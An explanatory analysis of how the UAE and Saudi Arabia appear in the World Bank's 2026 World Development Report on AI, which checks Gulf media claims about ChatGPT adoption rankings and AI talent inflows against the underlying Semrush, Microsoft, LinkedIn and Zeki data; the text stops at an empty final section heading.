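# The UAE and Saudi Arabia in the World Bank's 2026 report on artificial intelligence

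## What the World Bank report is and why two rich Gulf states appear in it

*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* is the 2026 edition of the World Development Report (WDR), the World Bank's annual study of a single development subject. Earlier editions covered schooling (2018), data (2021) and standards (2025). This one came out in August 2026 and is about what artificial intelligence (AI) means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries.

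The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are not among those countries. The Bank classifies both as high-income economies, like Australia and Singapore. Gulf ministries and news outlets still welcomed the report as recognition of their countries' progress. They pointed to heavy use of ChatGPT in the UAE, the country's Falcon models, private investment in Saudi AI companies and both countries' ability to attract AI talent.

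Gaurav Nayyar directed the World Bank team that wrote the report, which is about poorer countries. Susan Athey of Stanford University and Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago were its academic leads, Akcigit until the end of June 2026. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, gave overall guidance and wrote the foreword, which is much more combative than the chapters. He calls the AI debate in rich countries self-absorbed and preoccupied with superintelligence and office jobs, and writes that developing economies "should tune out much of this noise". For Gill, the question for them is whether they will again arrive late to a technological revolution.

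In the foreword, Gill writes that the report's guidance on drawing up a national AI strategy is meant first for poorer countries, but that "even small high-income economies" can use it. This is the closest the foreword comes to addressing a country like the UAE.

### Capabilities, concentration, complements

Nayyar's team treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that changes a whole economy and keeps improving for decades, as steam power and electricity did. They say the effect of such a technology on a poor country depends on its capabilities, the concentration of its production and its complements. The first part of the report has a chapter on each of these. The later parts cover economic, social and political effects, and then what governments should do. The report is more than 340 pages long.

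Capabilities are what AI can do that earlier machines could not. Computers took over routine clerical work and robots routine manual work, but AI can also handle tasks that call for judgement, such as reading a medical scan or telling a farmer what is wrong with a crop. Poor countries are short of people who can do these things. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7, and training a physician takes almost a decade. The team therefore expects AI to bring the largest gains where experts are scarcest. It also warns that the same abilities threaten call-centre jobs and help fraudsters.

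Concentration refers to how few companies and countries make the technology. Of the 17 leading listed companies in the team's table, 13 are based in the United States or China, and none is from the Gulf. The team uses a projection that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will together make about $775 billion in capital investments in 2026. Everyone else depends on suppliers they do not control, but they can rent or download models that somebody else has already paid to train. The team regards this as the real opportunity for developing countries.

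Complements are the things AI needs around it to work. The team calls some of them "analog", such as electricity, internet access, literacy and competent institutions. Others are digital, such as computing power, data in local languages and people with technical skills. The missing complement can be small. Google Health built a tool that screens photographs of the eye for a complication of diabetes, but in Thai clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' pictures because the lighting differed from that in the model's training images.

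The team therefore recommends a sequence of pathways: adopt and adapt, then advance. Adopting means using existing AI tools. Adapting means fitting them to local languages, laws and conditions, for instance by retraining an open model on local data. Advancing means building new frontier technology, along with the chips and data centres behind it. Each step costs more than the one before. The team expects adaptation to bring developing countries the biggest benefits, and describes building frontier models as "not a realistic goal in the near future" for most of them. On its web page for the report, the World Bank also says that developing countries can benefit from AI without building "trillion-dollar, all-purpose models".

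The UAE fits awkwardly into this scheme. Right after telling most developing countries that frontier models are out of reach, the team writes that a few countries "are making inroads" and names the UAE's Falcon alongside India's Sarvam AI and the African model InkubaLM. A high-income state thus serves as an example in a passage about what poorer states can hope for, and the passage doesn't compare the UAE's resources with India's or Africa's. A finance minister in a low-income country who took Falcon as a precedent would be going against the advice on the same page.

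### Where the two countries appear

The WDR does not rank countries on AI overall, and it contains no combined score from which anyone could make such a ranking. Some of its charts and notes rank countries, but each uses a single measure, such as private investment or the movement of researchers, and a country can rank high on one and be missing from another. The Bank grades governments in other publications, including its 2025 GovTech Maturity Index, which is separate from the WDR. *World Bank 2026 Report Highlights Saudi Arabia's Progress in AI Investment* (2026), a 12 August statement by Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), cites that index, in which the kingdom came second.

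The UAE and Saudi Arabia turn up in scattered places, several of them endnotes. The mentions include these:

| Place in the WDR | What is there | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Overview, pp. 2 and 14; chapter 3, p. 88 | Falcon as an example of a model built for local needs | UAE |
| Overview, p. 8; chapter 2, p. 75 | Falcon, or the Technology Innovation Institute that makes it, in lists of open models and their developers | UAE |
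| Overview, p. 12; chapter 2, p. 71 | National output, as a yardstick for American companies' spending on AI | UAE |
| Overview, endnote on p. 33 | The 15 leading countries for private AI investment | Saudi Arabia |
| Overview, endnote on p. 34 | Governments that answered a World Bank survey | Both |
| Chapter 2, pp. 72–73 and an endnote | Movement of AI researchers and workers between countries | Both |
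| Chapter 4, p. 132 | The 20 countries with the most ChatGPT users per internet user | UAE |

According to MCIT, the report also describes how Saudi Arabia combines tax incentives with special economic zones to attract data centres, and it presents a Saudi data platform linking more than 60 government entities as a model. A state body, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), runs the platform.

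Falcon and these policy examples are things that the two states, or bodies they back, have done. Most of the other entries appear because the report draws on worldwide data that includes the two countries. The clearest case is a chart that shows the UAE's 2025 output, $572 billion, next to the $775 billion that the five American companies will spend. The UAE's bar, like those for Argentina, Thailand and Pakistan, is there to show how large that spending is, not to report a finding about AI in the country.

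The Bank also surveyed governments. It sent the survey to authorities in 129 economies, and 57 completed the core questions on how governments use AI and what hinders them. An endnote lists Saudi Arabia and the UAE among the 17 high-income respondents. However, the charts of obstacles to government AI use combine their answers with those of the other richer economies and compare them with answers from 24 poorer ones, so they don't show how either country answered.

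The report's main new source on business is a survey of more than 4,000 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. The survey did not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so the report's material on them lacks this new evidence about what companies do with AI and what stops them.

Most of the talent figures belong in the chapter on concentration, which maps who holds which parts of the AI industry. The two Gulf states have a more substantial role here because such a map has to include rich countries. The WDR contrasts the dominance of the United States in top researchers with the wider range of countries that attract AI workers more generally, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. MCIT places the same figures under "Capabilities", as though the word meant a country's skills, but in the WDR it means what AI itself can do.

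### Who advised the team

Saudi Arabia had a visible part in the preparation of the report. Abdullah Alswaha, the minister who heads MCIT, sat on a ten-member high-level advisory panel. Four other members held government posts:

- Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, Morocco's minister of digital transition and administrative reform
- Ryu Je-Myung, South Korea's vice minister of science and ICT
- S. Krishnan, secretary of India's ministry of electronics and information technology
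- Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister of communications, innovation and digital economy

Karan Bhatia heads global affairs and public policy at Google, and Kate Kallot co-founded and runs Amini, a Kenyan AI company. The remaining members were Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the American organisation Humane Intelligence; Albert Park, chief economist of the Asian Development Bank; and Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital and emerging technologies. A separate committee of academics, including the economists David Autor and Michael Kremer, also advised the team.

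Two of the ten organisations that hosted consultation sessions were linked to Saudi Arabia: the Saudi Competitiveness and Business Center and the World Bank Group–Saudi Arabia Knowledge Hub. The other hosts included the Delhi School of Economics, the Indian company Infosys, a University of Chicago centre and the finance department of China's Zhejiang province.

The team also thanks a long list of organisations for their "inputs". Thirteen are Saudi, including MCIT, SDAIA and the AI company Humain. India and the United States each have more than twenty. The list includes no organisation from the UAE, although the team apologises for any accidental omissions.

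MCIT reasonably presents Alswaha's seat as a reflection of the kingdom's presence in international discussion of AI policy. Nothing in the acknowledgments suggests that the seat led to favourable treatment. The team thanks the panel for "suggestions and guidance" without saying what anyone suggested or attributing any passage about Saudi Arabia to Saudi advice. The pattern of mentions does not suggest favourable treatment either, since the UAE has no seat on the panel and no body on the list but appears in more of the places in the table above than Saudi Arabia does. The investment and talent figures that Saudi officials quote come from outside the Bank, mainly from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly compilation of statistics.

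### What the Bank vouches for

The World Bank states on the copyright page that it "does not guarantee the accuracy, completeness, or currency of the data" in the report and accepts no responsibility for errors. It adds that the findings do not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank, its board members or the governments they represent, and that citing other people's work does not mean endorsing it. The report team says it used several AI models to code and label unstructured data, and others to shorten and clarify drafts, and that its own members reviewed and verified every judgement.

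Much of this is standard legal caution for a copyright page, not an admission that the numbers are bad. But there is some reason to take it literally. In the foreword, Gill writes that more than a third of jobs in high-income economies are susceptible to automation by AI. In the overview, the team puts the share of such jobs open to automation by generative AI at 14.2 percent. Neither passage reconciles the two figures. They may rest on different definitions, since generative AI is only one kind of AI and the team notes elsewhere that estimates shift a lot with the cut-off chosen.

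The sentence about citation probably matters most for the Gulf claims. When a ministry announces that the World Bank has placed a country in the top ten for private AI investment, it is relying on a figure from Stanford. The Bank's team copied that figure into an endnote, and the Bank does not guarantee it, according to the publication's copyright page.

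## The UAE's place in the list of heavy ChatGPT users

In *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, published in Gulf News on 7 August 2026, Ata wrote that the World Bank had ranked the UAE among the top ten countries "for ChatGPT usage relative to internet users". Ata took this as a sign of rapid uptake by individuals and businesses, but gave neither an exact rank nor a page number. The passage in the WDR that fits the description is on page 132, and it is about a top 20.

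### Two overlapping lists

The UAE is among the 20 countries with the most ChatGPT users per internet user, which is how the World Bank team measures AI adoption in Figure 4.11 of the WDR. The figure also shows the 20 largest exporters of AI-enabling goods, such as semiconductors, electronics and equipment for data centres. The UAE is not among these exporters, and Saudi Arabia is in neither group. Eight countries are in both: China, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, Sweden, Belgium, Canada and Switzerland.

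The diagram names the countries without giving ranks or percentages. It is meant to show that the countries where people use AI most are often the ones that earn most from producing it, and this point doesn't depend on each country's exact rank in adoption. The UAE is one of the exceptions, since it uses a lot of AI but isn't a big exporter of the goods AI depends on.

The words "top 10" appear two pages earlier, but they refer to foreign investment in data centres, and the team names Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia. The headline may have come from the layout of the diagram, though this is only a guess. The UAE is the tenth of the 12 names in the adoption-only part, so a reader who missed the eight countries in the overlap and took those 12 for the whole ranking would put it tenth.

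### From website visits to a share of internet users

The adoption figures come from a World Bank working paper, *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025). The paper tracks visits to the 60 most popular websites for generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. It uses data from Semrush, a company that estimates website traffic.

Semrush estimates web traffic from the browsing of a large panel of people, along with information from tracking codes and server logs. It observes about 25 billion web addresses a day and uses machine-learning models to turn this data into monthly estimates for each site, including the number of visits and of different visitors. It assigns visitors to countries by their internet (IP) addresses.

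Liu and colleagues then divide a country's ChatGPT visitors by its number of internet users, which they take from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The result is the share of internet users who visited ChatGPT that month. It captures how widespread use is, but someone who asked a single question counts as much as someone who worked with ChatGPT every day. To capture intensity as well, they also calculate visits per user. The two are linked by a simple identity:

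visits per internet user = (users ÷ internet users) × (visits ÷ users)

Semrush estimated that 7.7 million people in the Netherlands made 63.4 million visits to ChatGPT in April 2025, or 8.2 visits each. The study's figures imply that the country had about 18 million internet users, so roughly 43 percent of them visited ChatGPT. Countries are included in the adoption set in Figure 4.11 based on this kind of percentage. Multiplying the 43 percent by 8.2 visits gives 3.5 visits per internet user.

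A country's position can depend on the measure. In Malta, 36.4 percent of internet users visited ChatGPT, a smaller share than in the Netherlands, but those visitors averaged 12 visits a month. Malta therefore ranks above the Netherlands on visits per internet user, with 4.4.

ChatGPT use varies much more with income than it does among these small European countries. In April 2025, 24.3 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. Among middle-income countries, the share was 5.8 percent in the upper group and 4.7 percent in the lower one, and in low-income countries it was only 0.7 percent. Every high-income country in Figure 4.11 for which the study's tables give a value is above 24.3 percent, so the UAE very probably is too.

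### The UAE's likely rank

The tables in the study contain no value for the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The data that would settle the UAE's place in the list are not public either. *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026* (Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues, 2026) lists the Semrush file as proprietary and leaves it out of the public download. Figure 4.11 is not among the figures it lists as using the file.

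The order of names in the diagram provides some indirect evidence. The table below lists the 12 adoption-only countries in that order, with the shares Liu and colleagues report for two months and the average of the two.

| Country, in the diagram's order | April 2024 (%) | April 2025 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 33.1 | 52.7 | 42.9 |
| Ireland | 30.1 | 41.2 | 35.7 |
| Denmark | 30.5 | 42.4 | 36.5 |
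| Australia | 28.8 | 41.8 | 35.3 |
| Lithuania | 24.7 | 46.3 | 35.5 |
| Norway | 28.4 | 39.2 | 33.8 |
| New Zealand | 27.2 | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| Malta | 26.0 | 36.4 | 31.2 |
| Iceland | 23.2 | 36.4 | 29.8 |
| United Arab Emirates | not given | not given | – |
| Israel | 18.8 | 37.1 | 28.0 |
| Estonia | 19.5 | 31.7 | 25.6 |

The averages fall almost steadily down the list, and any two consecutive countries that are out of order differ by less than one percentage point. So the list probably runs from the highest share to the lowest, using data from between the two months or averaged over a longer period. If so, the UAE was just below Iceland.

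That would rule out a place in the top ten. Nine countries come before the UAE in the adoption-only part. Singapore and the Netherlands, both in the overlap, were well ahead of Iceland in both months, and the team gives China a value of 53 percent. With those 12 countries ahead of it, the UAE is 13th at best. If all eight overlap countries are ahead of it, it would be 18th at worst.

Data on visits also give reason to doubt that the UAE was in the top ten, at least in April 2025. Liu and colleagues list the 30 economies with the most ChatGPT visits per internet user that month, and the last of them has 2.3. The UAE is not on the list, so its figure was presumably no higher. To be among the ten countries with the largest share of users, it would have needed more than Israel's 37.1 percent. People in the UAE who used ChatGPT would then have visited it, on average, at most about six times a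 month. The average in high-income countries was eight, and none of the 30 listed economies was below 6.8, so this is possible but would be unusual.

Neither argument is conclusive, partly because Figure 4.11 does not match the study's latest numbers. In April 2025, Czechia had a share of 35.9 percent and the United States had 28.9 percent, but only the United States is in the adoption set. Nine other countries in the study's table are also missing from the set despite having higher shares than the United States that month. The April 2024 shares fit much better, since the 16 highest in the table all belong to countries in the set. The WDR's note to the figure does not give the month or period the team used.

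### What website traffic misses

The ranking was already old when Gulf newspapers reported it. The Semrush series ends in May 2025, 15 months before the WDR came out, and Figure 4.11 may rest partly on data from 2024. Over the year to April 2025, the number of ChatGPT users worldwide grew by 42 percent, to 555 million, and use grew much faster in some countries than in others. Lithuania's share rose from 24.7 to 46.3 percent, passing those of Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands. The data in the related *World Development* article by Liu and Wang, two of the researchers, stop even earlier, in March 2024, and the economics blog post *Who on earth has been using generative AI?* (2026) calls them "a bit dated now".

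Semrush's data also cover some kinds of use better than others. They include visits through a phone's browser, but activity inside apps only where Semrush can observe it. They miss people who reach a model through other software, and companies that run models on their own systems or connect to them directly. Liu and colleagues say that such professional use is outside the scope of their data. An employee who opens the ChatGPT website at work does count, but a high share of visitors is weak evidence of the uptake by businesses that Ata inferred from it.

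Semrush also assigns some visits to the wrong place, because a virtual private network (VPN) routes a person's connection through a server elsewhere, often in another country. Liu and colleagues think this matters more in small or offshore economies than in large markets, and the UAE is small by that standard. The error could make the UAE's count too low, because it misses residents who connect through a foreign server, or too high, because it includes foreigners who connect through a server in the UAE.

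In earlier work, Liu and Wang found that Semrush's estimates agreed well with Google searches, app downloads and other traffic data. Semrush's coverage is weakest where people use search engines such as Baidu or Yandex, which is a serious problem for China but probably a minor one for the Gulf. Still, the estimates are too imprecise for small differences in rank to mean much. For Singapore, the highest-ranked country, the study gives 80 percent in the text and 75.2 percent in a table, and doesn't explain the difference.

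A count of ChatGPT users also leaves out people who use only a rival. ChatGPT received 77 percent of visits to the 60 tools in April 2025, down from 89 percent two years earlier. DeepSeek, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok followed with much smaller shares. In most countries, ChatGPT use is still a reasonable measure of chatbot use overall, but it becomes less reliable each year.

This method does not work for China, where few people use ChatGPT, so the WDR replaced the Chinese figure with an estimate of 53 percent based on the use of other AI platforms. Semrush recorded 47.2 million visits to ChatGPT from China in April 2025. At the average frequency for upper-middle-income countries, that is about six million people, well under 1 percent of the more than one billion Chinese who use the internet. The adjustment is reasonable, because a measure of AI adoption that showed almost none in China would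 be absurd. But the figures for the other 19 countries in the top 20 cover ChatGPT alone. Without the adjustment, China would drop out of the top 20 and every country behind it would move up one place. On the reading above, the UAE would then be 12th at best.

The UAE's ranking also partly reflects who lives there. Most residents are foreign nationals, and many of them came to work, so the country has relatively few old people. Liu and Wang (2025) found that users of generative AI are disproportionately young, highly educated and male. In the first version of that paper, Liu and Wang (2024) also found more use in countries with higher incomes, younger populations, better digital infrastructure and better English. Most of these factors favour high use in the UAE, although its many manual workers probably reduce it. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about Emirati citizens, who are a minority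 of the people it covers.

### First place in Microsoft's ranking

Microsoft's ranking of AI use is better and newer evidence than Figure 4.11 that people in the UAE use AI heavily. Microsoft publishes the ranking regularly and bases it on the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The latest edition came out on 22 September 2026 and covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the UAE was first with 73.3 percent and Singapore was second with 64.3 percent, while the world average was 18.8 percent, according to a Thai-language report that the news site RYT9 published on 28 September 2026.

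The UAE has held first place for some time, and its share has kept growing. It was 59.45 percent in the October 2025 edition, according to tbreak's *UAE beats the world on AI adoption*. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put it at 64.0 percent at the end of 2025, and its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put it at 70.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The United States ranked 21st that quarter, with 31.3 percent.

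Microsoft starts with anonymised usage data from its own products, then scales the numbers up to allow for devices it can't see. The news site CoinGeek mentions adjustments for each country's mix of operating systems and devices, and tbreak mentions a further scaling factor for mobile phones. The more people in a country rely on phones and on computers without Windows, the more its score depends on these adjustments. Microsoft writes that "no single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception", but calls its measure the strongest available for comparing countries. Microsoft also sells AI products, and outsiders can't check its raw data or Semrush's.

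| | ChatGPT users per internet user | Microsoft's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a user | Visitors to ChatGPT in a month | People who used any generative AI product in a quarter |
| Divided by | Internet users | People aged 15 to 64 |
| Source of the data | Semrush's estimates of web traffic | Usage data from Microsoft's products, scaled up |
| Latest period | Spring 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
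| UAE | In the top 20, probably 13th to 18th | 1st, 73.3% |
| Singapore | 1st, 75.2% (April 2025) | 2nd, 64.3% |
| United States | In the top 20, 28.9% (April 2025) | 21st, 31.3% (first quarter of 2026) |
| Saudi Arabia | Outside the top 20 | 25th |

### Why the UAE does better with Microsoft

The later date explains little of the difference in rank, because the UAE was already first in Microsoft's edition of October 2025.

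Microsoft's use of a different population as the denominator does not explain it either, and should even lower the UAE's relative position. Where nearly everyone is online, internet users include many children and pensioners. Microsoft excludes both groups from its denominator, which raises a country's score most where they are numerous. Norway should therefore gain more than the UAE, where so many residents are of working age.

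The two measures also differ in what they count as use. Microsoft counts users of any generative AI product, so its figure includes someone in Dubai who uses only Copilot or Gemini, while the ChatGPT figure does not. Microsoft also measures use over a quarter rather than a month, which makes occasional users more likely to be counted. If many people in the UAE use AI but don't use it often, that would raise the country's position in Microsoft's ranking and would also fit its absence from the list of economies with the most ChatGPT visits per internet user. Microsoft's scaling for phones may also contribute. No published figures separate these effects.

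Singapore's figures give reason for caution about the exact percentages, including the UAE's 73.3 percent. Singapore's share was higher in the Semrush data for April 2025, which cover only ChatGPT, than in Microsoft's data for all AI products more than a year later. Use of AI in Singapore is unlikely to have fallen in between, so either at least one of the figures is quite inaccurate or the measures differ too much to compare. Still, the UAE is probably among the heaviest users in the world, since two companies with quite different methods both place it there.

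Saudi Arabia ranks lower than the UAE on both measures, but it rose from 30th to 25th on Microsoft's between the first and second quarters of 2026, the biggest climb of any country, according to RYT9. Microsoft counted 26 economies with a share above 30 percent in the first quarter, so Saudi Arabia, then in 30th place, had at most 30 percent, less than half the UAE's share.

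## AI talent moving to the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Gulf newspapers and the Saudi ministry also cited the WDR as evidence that AI experts are moving to their countries. The WDR supports this with two measures, which much of the coverage mixed up. LinkedIn's measure covers the broad AI workforce, including data scientists and machine-learning engineers. The measure from the data firm Zeki covers a much smaller group of researchers and inventors with a record of original work.

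In 2025 the UAE came second on the LinkedIn measure and Saudi Arabia came fourth. On the Zeki measure that year, Saudi Arabia came third and the UAE tied with Spain for fourth. The World Bank took both sets of figures from the AI Index.

### AI workers on LinkedIn

On page 73, the WDR lists the five economies with the highest net flow of AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025: Luxembourg, the UAE, Australia, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland. It omits the values, but its source, the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), puts Luxembourg at 5.23 and the UAE at 4.40, well ahead of Australia (1.79), Saudi Arabia (1.77) and Switzerland (1.72). The United States has 1.22.

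OECD.AI, an AI policy site that publishes LinkedIn figures of the same kind, explains the method in its note *LinkedIn data*. When members change the location on their profile from Paris to London, LinkedIn counts a migration. It treats members as AI talent if they hold an AI job or list AI engineering skills such as machine learning or computer vision. Being good at prompting ChatGPT does not count. The calculation is then:

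net flow per 10,000 members = (arrivals − departures) ÷ (all LinkedIn members in the country) × 10,000

The UAE's 4.40 therefore means that for every million LinkedIn members in the country, 440 more AI workers arrived than left. Because this is a rate, a small country can rank above a large one that gains more workers in total. The United States gains more AI workers than the UAE if it has at least 3.6 times as many LinkedIn members. It almost certainly does, since its population is about 31 times as large.

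The inflow is substantial relative to the UAE's existing AI talent. Stanford HAI's charts show that roughly 0.7 percent of the country's LinkedIn members are AI talent, or 70 in every 10,000. A net gain of 4.4 per 10,000 members adds about 6 percent to that group in a year.

The exact values are less certain than two decimal places suggest. Stanford HAI gives the 2025 figures twice, in a ranking and in a set of charts for 2021–25, and the numbers differ. The text beside the charts doesn't explain why.

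| Economy | 2025 value in the ranking | 2025 value in the charts for 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 5.23 | 7.76 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.40 | 6.52 |
| Australia | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.77 | 2.02 |
| Switzerland | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| United States | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Cyprus | 0.62 | 2.93 |
| Ireland | not in the top 15 | 2.48 |

The UAE ranks second in both sets. Saudi Arabia ranks fourth in the first set but sixth in the second, behind Cyprus, Ireland and Switzerland, so its place in the World Bank's list of five depends on which chart the team used.

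The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026) correctly reported the UAE's second place in June, two months before the WDR came out, but it called the ranking global, and the charts for 2021–25 cover only 50 economies. These do not include China or Qatar, another rich Gulf state that might compete for the same people.

The share of LinkedIn members in the UAE who count as AI talent grew by 121 percent between 2019 and 2025, the fastest growth that Stanford HAI lists, as Gulf News' *UAE records world's highest increase in AI talent concentration over six years* reported. India followed with 120 percent and Saudi Arabia with 113 percent. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads in AI security, privacy, cryptography and women's empowerment* wrongly ranked Saudi Arabia first on this measure.

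Both Gulf countries started from a low base, and neither is among the 15 countries with the highest share, which range from Cyprus at 0.95 percent to Israel at 2.1 percent. Migration probably doesn't account for all of the growth. An increase of 121 percent over six years is about 14 percent a year, while the 2025 inflow added 6 percent to the UAE's AI talent, or 9 percent using the higher of the two values. If 2025 was typical, some of the growth must have come from people already in the country who moved into AI jobs or added AI skills to their profiles.

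### Top AI authors and inventors

Zeki tracks about 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, data collections or new models. Stanford HAI uses Zeki's data to count how many of them live in each of 21 countries and how many move. The UAE has the fewest, with 3,090, and Saudi Arabia the second fewest, with 3,430, compared with 220,520 in the United States. The UAE does better relative to its population, with 28 per 100,000 inhabitants, slightly more than France but far fewer than Singapore's 110.

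The World Bank team uses these data in Figure 2.2 to show how strongly the United States has attracted top talent. It writes that the country had "an average net flow of more than 195" such people between 2011 and 2024. This is a monthly average, although the unit appears only in the note below the chart. The chart's value for the United States, 197, is therefore equivalent to a net gain of about 2,400 people a year.

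The 2025 values are monthly too. Each is a 12-month rolling average, meaning that Zeki adds up a year's arrivals, subtracts the departures and divides by 12. The published numbers bear this out, since all 21 of them are whole numbers of twelfths once rounding is allowed for. Multiplying by 12 therefore recovers the number of people:

- UAE: 2.58 × 12 = 31
- Saudi Arabia: 3.08 × 12 = 37
- United States: 26.00 × 12 = 312

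The table shows these values beside the long-run averages in Figure 2.2. Nayyar and colleagues say they built that figure from the data file for the AI Index's chart of net flows, so the columns belong to the same series.

| Country | Top AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Average monthly net flow, 2011–24 | Monthly net flow, 2025 | People gained or lost in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 197 | 26.00 | 312 |
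| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 20 | 5.17 | 62 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | −1 | 3.08 | 37 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | 1 | 2.58 | 31 |
| Spain | 9,170 | −6 | 2.58 | 31 |
| Denmark | 3,900 | 2 | 2.08 | 25 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −2 | −2.58 | −31 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 17 | −2.42 | −29 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 13 | −7.08 | −85 |
| India | 50,460 | −200 | −16.92 | −203 |

The 2025 values also appear in endnote 20 of the WDR's second chapter, which lists the top countries as the United States, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia, "as well as Singapore, Spain, and the United Arab Emirates (2.58)". Singapore does not belong on that list, because its value in the AI Index is −2.58, meaning that it is losing talent. The WDR team seems to have dropped the minus sign.

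A gain of 31 or 37 people is small, and a single new research centre could account for it. But both Gulf states have so little AI talent that they added about 1 percent to their totals in 2025, compared with 0.14 percent for the United States. The rankings depend on small differences, with only 12 people a year separating Saudi Arabia in third place from Denmark in sixth.

### What the American decline does to the ranking

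The Gulf figures look stronger partly because the net flow to the United States fell by 92 percent between 2022 and 2025. At its peak in 2022, that flow was 324.6 people a month, or about 3,900 over the year, which was more than the total number of top AI authors and inventors living in either the UAE or Saudi Arabia in 2025. The UAE's gain of 31 people equals 10 percent of the American gain in 2025 but less than 1 percent of the American gain in 2022.

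Net gains also fell in other countries that used to attract many researchers. Germany and Canada went from clear gains to losses, and Britain's gain fell to about a quarter of its long-run average. The UAE ranked tenth of the 21 countries by average net gain for 2011–24. Even if its gain had stayed at about 12 people a year, it would have risen to sixth in 2025 because so many of the countries above it declined. The actual increase to 31 people only moved it from sixth to joint fourth.

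Saudi Arabia changed more. It used to lose about as many people a year as the UAE gained, and in 2025 it gained 37.

Some of the American decline may come from how Zeki collects its data. Stanford HAI explains in the appendix to the AI Index that Zeki takes people's careers from public sources online. Because people often update their profiles late, Zeki keeps them in their last known country until something shows that they have left, so anyone who moved in 2025 without recording it would count as having stayed. This understates movement in the latest year and would shrink both large gains and large losses. India's average loss did shrink from 200 people a month to 17 in 2025, but the same pattern would appear if far fewer Indian researchers were moving to the United States.

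Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), an online summary, says the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with a drop of 80 percent in the last year. Zeki Data had predicted such a shift. Its April 2025 press release, *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent*, says American dominance in AI is "fast eroding" as leading experts take their skills elsewhere. The decline is probably real, but a drop of 80 percent in one year is so steep that later profile updates could well reduce the figure.

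### Two mistakes in the newspapers

The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan covered the WDR on 6 August 2026 and said the UAE led the world in net inflow of top AI authors and inventors, with "2.58 points" (*البنك الدولي*, 2026). A day later, Ata wrote in Gulf News that the UAE had "ranked first globally" with "a score of 2.58".

The UAE's figure was 2.58 people a month, level with Spain and behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. The endnote that gives this figure lists the three higher ones first. Calling the figure a score or points obscures the fact that it is a count of people.

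Al Bayan also gave the UAE's average for 2011–24 as −2 and called the change a radical shift. The correct figure is 1; the two bars at −2 in Figure 2.2 belong to Israel and Singapore. Ata left out the number but still described the 2025 result as "a sharp reversal" of the historical average. The UAE had been gaining people all along, though only about one a month. Of the two Gulf states, only Saudi Arabia went from losing top talent to gaining it.

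MCIT, the Saudi ministry, correctly quotes Saudi Arabia's figure of 3.08 but doesn't say that it is monthly or that it put the country third. Its list of leaders on the LinkedIn measure includes Luxembourg, Australia and Switzerland alongside Saudi Arabia but leaves out the UAE.

### What LinkedIn and Zeki miss

LinkedIn's data comes from what members report, so it misses AI workers who have no profile or who move without updating their location. It can also count people who haven't moved, such as a job-seeker abroad who lists Dubai to attract recruiters there. OECD.AI limits its own sample to countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40 percent of the labour force, with an exception for India, and warns that differences in coverage can distort figures that depend on membership.

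Another reason the LinkedIn figure may not show that the UAE is especially attractive to AI workers is that most of the country's residents are foreigners, so it probably has a high inflow in many occupations. Showing that AI workers are a special case would require the same rate for other workers, such as accountants or nurses, and the AI Index doesn't give it.

As a partial check, LinkedIn data show that AI hiring outpaced overall hiring in 2025 by 8.6 percent in the UAE and 5.5 percent in Saudi Arabia, compared with 9.0 percent in the United States. AI hiring also outpaced overall hiring in most other countries.

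Zeki seems to count mostly moves among the 21 countries in its data, a gap that may matter more for the Gulf than for Europe or America. In 2025, the countries with gains attracted 502 people in total, and those with losses lost 498. The averages for 2011–24 also nearly cancel out, as they would if each arrival in one of the countries were a departure from another. If Zeki also counted moves from the rest of the world, a group with so many rich countries should show a clear overall gain. A researcher who moves to Riyadh from Cairo or Karachi may therefore not appear in the figures, and neither would one who leaves for Doha. The true flows in and out of the Gulf could be quite different from 37 and 31. Zeki also excludes China, another large source of researchers.

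The two measures can also give different results for the same country. Singapore gained 1.36 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025 but lost 31 of Zeki's top authors and inventors. Australia ranked third on the LinkedIn measure but had a small loss on Zeki's. The UAE and Saudi Arabia did well on both, which is better evidence that they were gaining AI talent in 2025 than either measure alone.

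The World Bank team concludes from the contrast between the two data sets that economies behind the frontier are "actively building competitive AI hubs". The LinkedIn figures are consistent with this, but they show only that people with AI skills arrived, not what they do in their new jobs or whether their work makes the country competitive.

### Why they come and whether they stay

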